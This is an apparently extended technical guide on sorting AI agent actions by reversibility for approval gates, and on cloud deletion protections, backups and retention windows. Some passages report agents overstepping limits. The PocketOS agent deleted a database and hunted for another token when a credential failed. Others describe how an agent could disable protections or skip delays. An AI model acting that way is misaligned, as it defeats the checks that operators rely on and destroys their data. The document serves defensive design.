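A company can lower the class of some actions by saving the earlier state before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi require the company to declare what it will save, how it would restore the copy and how long it will keep it. The software must confirm the copy before the call runs, and the audit record must identify the copy the decision relied on. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class.

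Overwriting a contract in the booking service's bucket is R4 if no earlier version exists. A program around the agent could reduce this to R1 by copying the file and checking that the copy is readable before allowing the overwrite. If the copy fails because the storage is full, the overwrite is still permanent. If the gate still applied the R1 rule, the agent could make a permanent mistake on its own. The gate has to treat the call as R4 and stop, as the published software did in every test with an unavailable copy.

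The lower class also lasts only as long as the copy does. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that saves a file's old contents in Git before each edit. The system can restore them only until Git clears out old data.

A saved copy of a file justifies a lower class only for changes to that file. It does not cover a payment, a change of access rights, a disclosure, or another program that starts when the file changes. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier checks that somebody has declared and confirmed a copy, but it does not make the copy or prove that it is complete. Copying 360 GB before every small update would be impractical, but a program could save the forty rows that the update will change.

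### The booking service before and after protection

The table applies the five classes to one mistaken action on each of the six resources. In the "before" column, the company has never changed its provider's default settings or made copies of its own.

| Mistaken action | Before protection | After protection |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the customer database | R4: the automatic snapshots disappear with it | R3: an engineer can load a copy from a second account that the agent can't reach |
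| Overwriting a signed contract in the bucket | R4: the old file is gone | R1: the bucket keeps the old version, and the agent may restore it if no outsider has opened the new one |
| Overwriting the Terraform state | R3: an engineer has to match each real resource to its configuration entry by hand | R1: the agent may restore the previous version, provided nobody has run Terraform in the meantime |
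| Pointing the main DNS record at the wrong server | R3: customers can't reach the site, and nobody noted the old value | R3: a saved value makes the repair quicker, but customers still can't reach the site until then |
| Deleting the encryption key | R4: the documents are unreadable | R3: the deletion takes effect after a waiting period, and an engineer can cancel it until then |
| Emailing a false cancellation to every customer | R4 | R4: a ten-minute outbox lets a person stop the message, but nobody can recall it once it has left |

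Only two of the six actions end in a class where the agent may act alone. A person should approve the other four, but the protections are still worth having for them because a day of repair work is much better than a permanent loss.

The R3 label for the database is slightly generous. If the newest copy is six hours old, six hours of reservations are permanently lost, and a strict reader would call that R4. R3 is defensible if the gap falls within the recovery point objective, because the company has decided in advance that it can bear that loss.

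The rows also affect each other. Old versions of a contract can't be read without the key that encrypts them, so deleting the key would remove the protection that made overwriting a contract R1. This is easy to miss when filling in such a table one resource at a time.

The outbox splits sending into two actions. Queueing a message is R1 as long as the agent can still remove it, while releasing it is R4. The agent could prepare mail freely and leave the release to a person.

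### Other ways to classify actions

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes, idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible, which correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. None of them corresponds to R3, which holds half of the booking service's actions after protection. A database that an engineer can restore from backup in a day would have to count as compensable, which would imply that the agent could restore it, or as irreversible, which would ignore the backup.

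The label "idempotent" is also risky. The paper uses it for actions that change nothing, but programmers use it for operations that have the same result however many times they run. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives deletion as an example of the usual meaning. An engineer who read the label that way could class a delete command as harmless.

The schemes classify email differently. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent message as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes three classes for agents that operate apps through their screens, also lists a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme classifies a sent message as R4. A correction may be good enough if the agent sent a guest the wrong check-in time, but it can't undo the disclosure of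 another guest's passport scan. A gate often can't distinguish these cases, so R4 is the better default.

*Revisable by Design* also calculates a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that either change nothing or allow exact undo. A company can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, and it may help in comparing two sets of tools. It is a poor basis for granting access because it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool or how much each can destroy. For example, an agent with nine read-only tools and one tool that deletes databases has a ratio of 0.9.

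Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down how another tool could undo it. There are five kinds of entry:

| Entry | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|
| Exact inverse | *w*, the author's confidence in the entry |
| Inverse that works only under a stated condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
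| Compensation with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Permanent use of something | 0 |
| Effect on the outside world | 0 |

Before each call, the software works out the current state from the database and the calls made so far. It then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call, and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. The software refuses any call whose sequence scores below 0.80. For instance, a compensation with a confidence of 0.95 passes with a score of 0.855 if the loss is 0.10, but fails with a score of 0.76 if the loss is 0.20.

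Checking the current state before every call is an advantage over a fixed list, but the decimal scores look more precise than hand-written weights can be. The software accepted 979 sequences, and 105 of them scored 0.81, so an author who chose slightly more pessimistic weights would have blocked all 105.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. In the shop, the software often refused returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately have wanted, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Another version, tested on the airline, recognised only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it improved scores about as much as the full method (0.087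 against 0.080). These results don't show that the full method works better than refusing changes. The task scores also measure completed tasks, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. They marked 333 tools (62%) as R0. Of the other 203, which change something, they marked 115 (57%) as R4.

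The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may differ from 57%, because the list counts each tool once, however often agents call it, and records the broadest effect the tool can have. The labels are also drafts that the authors wrote and checked with the help of AI.

They then compared their labels with the hints that MCP servers can attach to their own tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes four true-or-false hints, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a server omits the hints, an application should assume the riskiest value for each. Applications must also distrust hints from servers they have no reason to trust, since a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files.

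To turn hints into classes, Waghmare and Sufi mapped read-only tools to R0 and any other tool that reaches outside systems to R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. They could compare these classes with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 (25%). The hint-based class was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33. If approval starts at R2, using the hints would have allowed 20 tools to run without approval that their own labels required, and 41 tools would have needed approval that those labels did not require. Ten tools they had labeled R4 came out as R0.

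Nobody established the correct label for each tool, so the differences do not give an error rate for either set of labels. A difference can mean that the hint is wrong, the draft label is wrong, or the mapping has no suitable class. No combination of hints maps to R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were bound to differ.

Many tools carry no usable hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found that 12.9% had a meaningful "destructive" hint (one on a tool not marked read-only). In a random sample of 2,766 tools, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8%. A company that relies on hints will mostly use the pessimistic defaults.

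In the third check, Sufi rated 148 of the tools. He agreed with the draft label for 75 (51%), chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6.

| Draft label | Tools in the list | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |

The overall 51% is not an accuracy rate either. Sufi is a co-author of the scheme, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI's suggestions in batches. Some suggestions were wrong, such as R0 for a browser search tool that has an option to write its results to a file. The average also doesn't describe the full list, because the sample included every R1 tool and nearly every R2 tool, and both classes are rare in the list.

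Of the 31 tools that the draft classed as R1 (restorable), Sufi left one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. The disagreements were partly about who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. Exact restoration depends on both, and they vary by installation, so a general list can't settle them. R1 is also the lowest class for actions that change something, and the suggested policy lets the agent take R1 actions without asking. A company should therefore check its R1 labels first.

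Even a yes-or-no label produces some disagreement. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models decide independently whether tools were destructive. The models agreed on 89% of them, which is 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people then labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers, and their joint verdict matched the models' for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. The models had labelled the other five destructive, while the people considered them reversible or harmless. Errors in that direction lead to some unnecessary approvals but no data loss.

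A company can classify its own resources without waiting for a reliable public list. The booking service has six, and an engineer can test a claimed R1 by performing the action on a test copy, undoing it with the agent's own credentials and comparing the result with the original.

### Disclosure, severity and stale labels

Any scheme built around recovery has trouble with disclosure, because restoring a backup doesn't make people forget what they have read. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, and do not allow a company to lower that class. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo in terms of consequences rather than commands, since reverting a local file does not retract a release that contained it. The consequences can also spread, as in Trofimov and Novikov's example of a supplier who acts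 on an offer that an agent later withdraws. Even a successful withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier has done, so the only dependable control is over when the offer becomes visible.

Side effects are harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi currently classify a change that happens to trigger a notification by how well somebody can reverse the change itself, and they accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Suppose cancelling a reservation in the booking service's database automatically emails the guest. The agent can restore the row in a second, but the guest may already have booked another room. Counting the email as an effect of the cancellation would be more sensible, and would make the cancellation R4.

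Reading data changes nothing, so it counts as R0, but it can be the first step in a leak. The software by Waghmare and Sufi therefore tracks the session. Once an agent has read data, the software classifies any call that could send data outside as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

Another objection is that reversibility is a poor measure of how much harm an action does. Permanently deleting yesterday's debugging logs is R4 and may bother nobody, while a wrong DNS record is R3 and can take the booking service offline on its busiest Saturday. Some schemes combine reversibility and harm. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, gives each action a single score from 0 to 1 based on its reversibility, how many people or things it affects, and how urgently somebody must reverse it. A reader who sees 0.6 can't tell which factor accounts for it, or whether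 a backup would lower it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes by both reversibility and consequence, and describes changes to permissions and production systems as irreversible. Engineers routinely reverse such changes, so the grade seems to reflect the possible harm more than the chance of recovery.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) rates the severity of an action from 0 to 6 by separately assessing whether the action is reversible, whether it reaches another party and whether it grants new access. Permanently deleting the user's own file is level 3, while sharing a file with an outsider is level 5, even though the owner can withdraw the access. That ranking makes sense for judging an attack, but it can't show where a backup would help.

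For recovery planning, it is simplest to record the class and the likely loss in separate columns. The debugging logs would be "R4, negligible" and the customer database "R3, up to a day offline". Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's *The Irreversibility Budget* combines the two only when deducting an action from a budget, and reversibility is one factor in the amount deducted. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave different losses even after every available remedy, so a budget that counted each as one action would be misleading.

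Labels also go out of date. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a tool's description can stop matching its code simply because nobody maintains the documentation. Settings may change even faster. If somebody shortens the bucket's retention window from 30 days to one, a mistake discovered on the third day can no longer be undone, even though neither the agent nor its tools have changed.

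One remedy is to calculate labels instead of writing them by hand. In the system by Eisenach and colleagues, each tool is built from a fixed set of permitted effects, such as changing files or pushing code to a server. Each effect has a limit on how far the system can undo it, and the tool gets the lowest limit among its effects. If a tool is declared more reversible than that, the system won't start. This check catches overstated labels, but people still set the limits, and the calculation can't detect that a backup job has stopped working. The system's label for unreviewed actions, "tame", also doesn't always mean reversible, because agents can push code without review if a person has approved the destination in advance, and nobody can undo a push.

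The booking service could look up the relevant facts at the time of each call. Before showing an engineer a request to delete the database, the gate would check the age of the newest copy in the second account. If the copy is older than the recovery point objective allows, or the check returns no result, the gate would show the request as R4.

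## How deletion protection, soft delete, versioning and snapshots work

Cloud providers offer most of the features that made the booking service's mistakes easier to repair. Some features block a delete request, some delay the deletion, and others keep an older copy after the resource is deleted. Every feature has gaps, and a single permission is often enough to turn it off.

### Deletion protection and prevent_destroy

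Deletion protection is a setting that prevents a resource from being deleted until someone turns the setting off. Suppose the booking service keeps its customer database on Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service, and an agent tries to delete it. If the setting is on, the agent gets an error and the database keeps running. AWS enforces the setting in its web console, command line and API, according to *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (AWS, 2018). Terraform uses the API, so the setting would have stopped the "terraform destroy" that deleted the DataTalks.Club database.

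Anyone with permission to modify the database can also turn off deletion protection. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* notes that this takes one command and causes no outage, so an agent with that permission needs two commands to delete the database instead of one. Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, has the same weakness. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* describes a checkbox that makes any deletion fail, but an ordinary edit to the database's settings can clear it.

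Deletion protection may be off from the start, depending on how the database was created. AWS turns it on by default for databases created in the console but does not mention such a default for those created through the API. AWS's *Backup retention period* explains that RDS keeps backups for seven days by default if the database was created in the console, but for only one day if it was created through the API. Microsoft turns on soft delete for files by default when a customer creates the storage in the Azure web portal. Agents and Terraform usually work through the API, so what they create may lack protections that an engineer has only ever seen switched on.

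Terraform has a setting called prevent_destroy, which an engineer adds to a resource's configuration. According to Scalr, a company that sells software for managing Terraform, any plan that would destroy the resource then fails with an error, even when someone runs "terraform destroy". Terraform makes this check before it sends anything to the provider, so the setting doesn't stop an agent that deletes the database with AWS's command-line tool.

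HashiCorp also warns that Terraform does not record prevent_destroy in its state file, so the rule is lost when the entry containing it is removed. If an agent removes the database's entry from the configuration, the next "apply" deletes the real database. An engineer who only wants Terraform to stop managing the database can add a "removed" block with "destroy = false", which works from version 1.7.

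Terraform's deletion checks are easy to confuse with the provider's. In a Terraform file for Cloud SQL, "deletion_protection" stops only Terraform from deleting the database, while "deletion_protection_enabled" turns on Google's own protection. A comment in Google Cloud's *Manage standard backups* explains the difference, but the sample file around it sets the first option to false and omits the second. An agent that copied the sample would create a database that Terraform could delete without being blocked.

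### What happens to a deleted database's backups

RDS makes automated backups every day and deletes them when the retention period ends, but it keeps manual snapshots until somebody deletes them.

In the delete request, the caller chooses whether RDS takes a final snapshot. Manual snapshots and automated backups replicated to another AWS region survive in every case. RDS permanently deletes the other automated backups unless the caller asks to keep them. The nightly snapshots that Grigorev was counting on were automated.

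In the console, a person has to type "delete me" before RDS deletes a database. On the command line, the deletion options are all part of a single command, and an agent may have a practical reason to choose the one that skips the final snapshot. RDS can't take that snapshot unless the database is in its normal "available" state. Paws' *Delete Db Instance*, a manual page for a library that calls AWS from the R programming language, adds that a caller can delete a failed database only by skipping the final snapshot. An agent trying to replace a broken database might therefore keep getting errors until it adds the option to skip.

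After a database is deleted, RDS makes no new automated backups and the retained ones expire on their original schedule, so with one-day retention they are gone after about a day. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* therefore strongly suggests taking a final snapshot as well. Somebody can also delete the retained backups early with a single command, which is given in AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*.

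AWS asks customers who delete a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. Grigorev got his data back within that period. AWS does not promise to find a copy, so recovery through support is a last resort.

Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* describes two separate settings for keeping backups after a database is deleted. One makes a final backup at the moment of deletion and keeps it for 30 days by default. The other retains the existing backups, which then belong to the surrounding project instead of the deleted database. Google removes the retained automated backups one per day, so with a seven-day setting, the newest disappears seven days after the deletion. On-demand backups, which somebody made by hand, stay until somebody deletes them or the project. A company that uses neither setting should assume that nothing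 will be left. An organisation-wide policy can require a final backup for every deletion, so that the backup doesn't depend on the caller's choice.

A single deleted database is easier to recover in Azure SQL Database. Customers can't disable automated backups, which are kept for seven days by default and up to 35. According to Microsoft, the service saves the end of a database's transaction log before deleting the database, so an engineer can restore it to the moment of deletion. But Microsoft's *Back up and restore a database for SQL Database* warns that deleting a server also deletes the automated backups of every database on it. Long-term backups, which are off by default, survive the server's deletion. Customers can keep them for up to ten years and restore them to another server.

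Microsoft's *Restore-AzSqlServer* documents a command, still in public preview, that also brings back a deleted server during a waiting period. For PostgreSQL, another database system on Azure, Microsoft's *Restore a deleted server in Azure Database for PostgreSQL flexible server* describes a restore that often succeeds but isn't guaranteed.

### Restoring to a chosen minute

Point-in-time recovery restores a database to a chosen moment by replaying its log of changes on an older copy. RDS combines its daily backup with logs it saves every five minutes. AWS's *Backup and recovery for Amazon RDS* explains that a customer can restore to any second in the retention period, usually up to about five minutes ago.

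Suppose an agent halves every room price in a booking service's database at 14:32, and an engineer asks to restore the database to its state at 14:31. The database provider loads last night's backup and replays the changes made between then and 14:31. Azure and Railway both put the result in a new database and leave the damaged one in place. The restored database would lack any reservations made after 14:31, so the engineer would probably copy the old prices into the damaged database instead of switching to the restored one.

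Deletion protection would not have helped here, because nobody deleted the database. A nightly snapshot contains the old prices but not the legitimate changes guesthouses made that morning.

If the provider does not turn on point-in-time recovery by default, a company has to do so before the damage happens. On Railway, recovery reaches back about four weeks, but no further than the first full copy made after the customer enables the feature, according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. On RDS, the feature relies on automated backups, so an agent with permission to modify the database can disable it by setting the backup retention period to zero days. That change briefly takes the database offline, so somebody would probably notice.

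### Soft delete and purge

Google Cloud Storage has soft delete on by default for every bucket. When an agent deletes or overwrites a file, the old contents disappear from normal listings, and for the next seven days nobody can do anything with them except list or restore them. Google Cloud says customers can extend the window to 90 days or switch the feature off, but can't destroy a soft-deleted file early.

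An agent with permission to update a bucket's settings can switch soft delete off, which makes any later deletions permanent. Files already in the waiting period can still be recovered until that period ends. Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* recommends waiting thirty seconds between switching the feature off and deleting files, to ensure that the deletions are permanent.

An agent asked to reduce the storage bill could reasonably turn off soft delete, because soft-deleted files cost money to store. Google publishes a single command that turns it off for every bucket in a project and a sample program that finds the buckets where it costs the most. The agent might well use both.

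Some services offer a purge, which destroys soft-deleted data before its retention period ends. Azure Key Vault, which stores encryption keys and passwords, keeps deleted items for 90 days by default. Purging one sooner requires a separate permission, so a company can let an agent delete keys without letting it purge them. Another setting, purge protection, blocks early purging altogether. According to Microsoft, it is off by default, but once it is on, nobody, including Microsoft, can override it.

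When somebody deletes a vault, Azure removes its role assignments (the records of who may use it). Restoring the vault does not bring them back, so an engineer has to create them again.

Some waiting periods are much shorter. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Cosmos DB (preview)* describes a feature of another managed database that keeps deleted resources for one day by default. An authorised user can purge them sooner.

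### File versions and delete markers

Amazon S3, AWS's file storage, can keep every version of a file. If the booking service has versioning on and an agent deletes a signed contract, S3 keeps the contents and adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the newest version. Requests for the contract then return a "404 Not Found" error (AWS, *Working with delete markers*). Deleting the marker restores the contract (AWS, *Managing delete markers*).

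An agent can still destroy a version by naming its identifier in the delete request. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* warns that nobody can undo this. A recoverable delete uses the same operation and differs only in leaving out the identifier. Emptying a bucket also deletes every version of every file, according to an answer on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post.

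Removing a delete marker means deleting it by its version identifier, so an agent with permission to restore contracts this way may also be able to destroy them. Letting the agent copy the old version back as a new one is safer because it doesn't require delete permission.

Old versions add to the storage bill, so companies often use lifecycle rules to remove them after a set number of days. If an agent shortens such a rule to one day, S3 will permanently remove nearly all the old versions, even though the agent never sent a delete request.

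### Immutable locks

An immutable backup is a copy that nobody covered by the lock can change or delete before a set date. S3 offers this through Object Lock, which requires a bucket with versioning and sets a retention date for each locked version. If an agent covered by the lock tries to delete a locked version before that date, S3 refuses. If the agent sends a delete request without a version identifier, S3 reports success but only adds a delete marker. A booking service that looks up a contract stored this way would then find it missing, although the locked version is still intact.

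Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special bypass permission can still delete the version. The request must include a line invoking the bypass, but AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* notes that the web console adds this line by default. An administrator with the permission could delete a protected backup in the console without realising that it was locked. In compliance mode, no user can delete the version or shorten the lock, not even the root user, who owns the account. The only way to delete the version before the lock expires is to delete the AWS account.

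A company that doesn't know how long it will need a backup can use a hold. While the hold is on, the lock always extends a chosen number of days into the future, and releasing the hold fixes the end date. If an agent releases a 30-day hold by mistake, the company has 30 days to notice before the lock expires. AWS suggests using holds to allow time to recover from ransomware and accidental deletion.

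A lock also preserves data that a company needs to delete. If a guest's passport scan ends up in a backup under compliance mode, the booking service can't delete it early, even if the guest asks. Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, chose not to use Object Lock for its digital collections because it occasionally has to delete material, according to its *Delete protection on the production storage service*.

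### Waiting periods for encryption keys

Deleting an encryption key can make a whole archive unreadable without changing any files. AWS therefore schedules the deletion for 7 to 30 days after the request, with 30 as the default, and an engineer can cancel it until then. After that, the data is lost permanently. AWS explains that a company can also limit which waiting periods a caller may choose, for example by requiring the full 30 days.

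The key stops working as soon as somebody schedules its deletion, and programs often start to fail, which reveals the mistake. But the failure may come late, because many AWS services encrypt files with a second key, called a data key, and use the main key only to unlock it. A program that has already unlocked its data key can continue until it needs the main key again. The booking service might not open its old identity papers for weeks, so a seven-day wait could pass without any error. AWS suggests an alarm that warns engineers when anything tries to use a key awaiting deletion. It also recommends disabling a key instead of deleting it if there is any doubt, because engineers can re-enable a disabled key at any time.

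The table summarises the protections. It leaves out copies that only the provider can restore.

| Protection | What is left after a delete request | Default and limits | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection (RDS, Cloud SQL) | The whole database | On by default for RDS databases created in the console | Permission to modify the database |
| Terraform's prevent_destroy | The whole resource, if the request comes through Terraform | Off until an engineer adds it | Removing the rule or the resource's entry; any request outside Terraform |
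| RDS automated backups | Copies in other regions, and any others that the caller chose to keep | 1 day (API) or 7 days (console); at most 35 | The delete request itself |
| RDS manual and final snapshots | The snapshots | No end date | Permission to delete snapshots |
| Cloud SQL final backup | A copy from the moment of deletion, if somebody enabled or requested it | 30 days; 1 to 365 for standard backups | Deleting the backup or the project |
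| Azure SQL automated backups | Copies up to the moment of deletion | 7 days; 1 to 35 | Deleting the server, unless the preview feature can restore it |
| Cloud Storage soft delete | The hidden file | 7 days; 7 to 90, or off | Switching it off before deleting; deleting the project |
| S3 versioning | Every version, behind a delete marker | No end date unless a lifecycle rule sets one | Deleting by version identifier; emptying the bucket; a lifecycle rule |
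| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | The locked version | Chosen by the customer | The bypass permission |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | The locked version | Chosen by the customer | Deleting the AWS account |
| AWS encryption keys | The key, which nobody can use unless an engineer cancels the deletion | 30 days; 7 to 30 | Nothing during the wait |
| Azure Key Vault | The hidden key or password | 90 days; 7 to 90 | The purge permission, unless purge protection is on |

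### Railway's 48-hour delay

In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab describes the design of Railway's soft delete, which the company first built for whole projects and then extended to volumes.

When a user deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway first checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-step login, asks for the second step. It then starts a workflow in Temporal, a program that runs long jobs and records their progress. If a server crashes on the first day, Temporal can resume the wait from that record. The workflow goes through these steps:

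1. It writes the planned deletion time, 48 hours away, into the volume's record.
2. It emails the project's administrators.
3. It waits until the 48 hours are over or a signal arrives. A signal is a message that another program sends to a running workflow.
4. If the signal cancels the deletion, the workflow clears the planned time, restores the volume and stops.
5. If no signal arrives, it starts a second workflow, which disconnects the volume from its services and destroys the data on the disk.

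If the first workflow fails, it clears the planned deletion time and reports the error. A fault is therefore more likely to leave an unwanted volume in place than to destroy a needed one.

The code deleted the volume immediately if the request did not ask for a delay, or did not include the user or the dashboard change it belonged to. Deletions through the API probably met one of these conditions, although Abdelwahab does not say so. It would have been safer to delay every deletion unless somebody explicitly asked for an immediate one.

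In May 2026, after the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that the API's volumeDelete operation would also wait 48 hours before deleting a volume. The command that the PocketOS agent sent would now leave the volume recoverable during that time.

In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, any new instruction other than the cancel signal also ends the wait, and the workflow goes straight to permanent deletion. This is useful for a customer who wants the data gone immediately, but an agent that can send such an instruction could skip the delay.

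### Each protection covers one layer

Railway's delay starts only when someone asks Railway to delete a volume. It therefore did not protect docrocket-mad, the customer who lost a schema to the command DROP SCHEMA CASCADE. PostgreSQL ran the command inside the volume, so Railway received no request to delete it.

The pinned answer refused the customer's request for help without saying whether an offsite disaster backup existed. Any copy Railway had made of the volume before the command ran would have contained the schema, so the refusal may reflect what Railway had agreed to restore as much as what it was technically able to restore.

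Before closing the thread, docrocket-mad suggested that Railway supply its databases with a trigger that reacts to destructive commands, or with an automatic export to separate storage. The trigger would work at the right layer, because PostgreSQL would run it before removing anything. The customer also wanted Railway's documentation to warn that its backup feature doesn't protect against DROP commands. This customer had no backups to restore, but the warning would be too pessimistic, because a volume backup made the night before would have contained the schema, and Railway recommends point-in-time recovery for this kind of mistake.

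Azure stores files in containers, and containers in a storage account, and each level needs its own protection. Soft delete for files brings back a deleted file, but not the files in a deleted container. Recovering those takes a separate feature, container soft delete. Microsoft's *Azure Blob storage* (2021) describes it as on by default, with a seven-day window, for accounts created in the web portal. Neither feature helps if somebody deletes the storage account, so Microsoft recommends putting a lock on the account. Soft delete for files also normally saves the old contents when somebody overwrites a file, but not if the file was in Azure's archive tier, the cheap storage meant for data that people rarely open.

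A company can find such gaps by picking one piece of data and asking how it would recover that data after losing each layer that contains it. For a reservation in the booking service, those layers are the row, the schema, the database, the project and the account. Point-in-time recovery might cover the loss of the row or the schema, and a final snapshot might cover the loss of the database, but only a copy outside the account would help if the account itself were lost.

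### Switches and backups within the agent's reach

A protection that the agent is allowed to switch off only delays it. The refusal helps if the agent has picked the wrong database, because the error gives it a reason to check the name. It helps much less if the agent is convinced the deletion is right. The agent can't tell from the error whether an engineer set the flag to protect live data or forgot to remove it from a test system, so turning it off may look like the obvious next step. The PocketOS agent similarly responded to a credential problem by searching for another token.

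Even an agent with full administrator rights can't shorten a compliance lock, purge a key from a vault with purge protection, or make AWS delete a key in less than seven days. These protections suit the few resources whose loss would be hardest to repair, if the company can accept that its own engineers can't speed up a deletion either.

The other common weakness is a backup that is deleted along with the original, as happened to PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. A backup can't protect against a single request that destroys both it and the original, so a company can check whether such a request exists for each of its backups.

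An agent may still be able to delete a backup that passes this check. A manual RDS snapshot survives the deletion of its database, but an agent that can delete the database may also be able to delete the snapshot. For Cloud SQL, Google offers "enhanced" backups, which it stores in a separate project for an enforced retention period. Restoring one backup can also delete others. On Railway, restoring Monday's volume backup deletes the ones from Tuesday and Wednesday, so an agent that picks too old a backup can't simply try a newer one.

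A customer who follows Railway's own guide can easily store a backup too close to the original. The guide says that only exports stored offsite survive the deletion of a project, but the instructions for its daily export script begin by creating the storage bucket in the same project. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is the better option because a single Railway token could otherwise give access to both the original and the export.

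Wellcome Collection combines several protections so that no single mistake removes everything. Its standard administrator roles can't delete or overwrite files in permanent storage, and S3 versioning gives staff 30 days to reverse an accidental deletion. Another copy is on Azure, where the platform team can't change anything. To delete from it, the team has to ask another department for access, which typically takes several days, and then remove a legal hold. An agent with all of the platform team's permissions therefore couldn't delete that copy by itself.

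## Setting retention windows and testing restores

Soft deletes and snapshots expire, so a company has to notice a mistake before they do. Suppose the booking service's agent finds a volume that no program seems to be using and deletes it on Friday at 18:00. The volume holds the guesthouses' invoices, and nobody looks for them until Monday at 09:00, 63 hours later. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, as Railway does, it will have permanently deleted this one on Sunday evening.

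### The retention condition

A retention window must be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake plus the time it takes to start recovery. Starting recovery means finding the right copy and reaching someone with permission to restore it. If that person is unavailable until 11:00 on Monday, the booking service needs a window of more than 65 hours. If Monday is a public holiday, it needs more than 89 hours. A seven-day window (168 hours) covers both cases.

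Snapshots need a slightly longer window, because their retention period starts when the provider takes them and not when the damage happens. At 18:00 on Friday, a snapshot from 02:00 is already 16 hours old. The full condition is therefore:

retention window > age of the last clean copy at the moment of damage + time to notice + time to start recovery

With nightly snapshots, the weekend example requires a retention window of more than 16 + 63 + 2 = 81 hours. The first term is zero for a soft delete, but for snapshots it can be as long as the interval between copies, which is 24 hours for nightly snapshots and seven days for weekly ones. With the one-day default retention for RDS databases created through the API, rows that an agent altered on Friday evening would have no clean copy left by Monday morning.

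When damage is gradual, the retention window has to cover the time since the first wrong row. If an agent's job corrupts ten reservations a night and somebody notices after four weeks, the company needs a copy from before the first night to repair them all.

Meeting the condition by only an hour or two is risky because a restore may fail and need a second attempt. An engineer who finds a copy close to expiry should duplicate it or extend its retention before doing anything else.

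### Loud and quiet failures

If the customer database goes missing, the website stops working and guesthouses phone within minutes, so the retention window mainly has to cover the time to start recovery. If an agent changes the check-in dates in forty rows, or overwrites a contract with a shortened version, everything keeps running and nobody gets an error message. The deleted invoices fall somewhere in between, because the loss is obvious once somebody looks for them.

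Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest ones involved minor corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. In Google's experience, people detect or report most data integrity problems and account hijackings within 60 days, so it sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data for longer. Netflix keeps deleted rows for 30 days. *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix*, by Netflix engineers Arvind and Liu, explains that problems usually show up within a week and that the other three weeks are a buffer.

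Neither company gives the full range of delays, and neither figure concerns agents. The Netflix system also removes mostly test accounts and former customers' records, so its mistakes may differ from those of an agent editing live data. The figures are still reasonable starting points for a company that has no data on its own delays.

A 30-day retention window can expire before anyone knows how much data is missing, as a 2012 loss at Google Music shows. On 6 February, Google first ran a new version of the program that removes songs after users delete them, and it also removed references to songs that users had kept. A user reported skipped tracks on 6 March, 29 days later. An engineer found a missing reference on 7 March, and on 8 March the team learned that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references. If Google had relied on a 30-day soft delete, the earliest losses would have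 become permanent on 7 March, a day before the team knew how many references were missing.

Experiments suggest that agents cause quiet failures too. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents and pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by expense category and then merging it again. After ten pairs, the three best models at the time had lost about 25% of the content on average, through rare but severe errors. One of them was Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. Most of the models handled Python code without loss, so the booking service's contracts are probably at greater risk than its scripts. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better.

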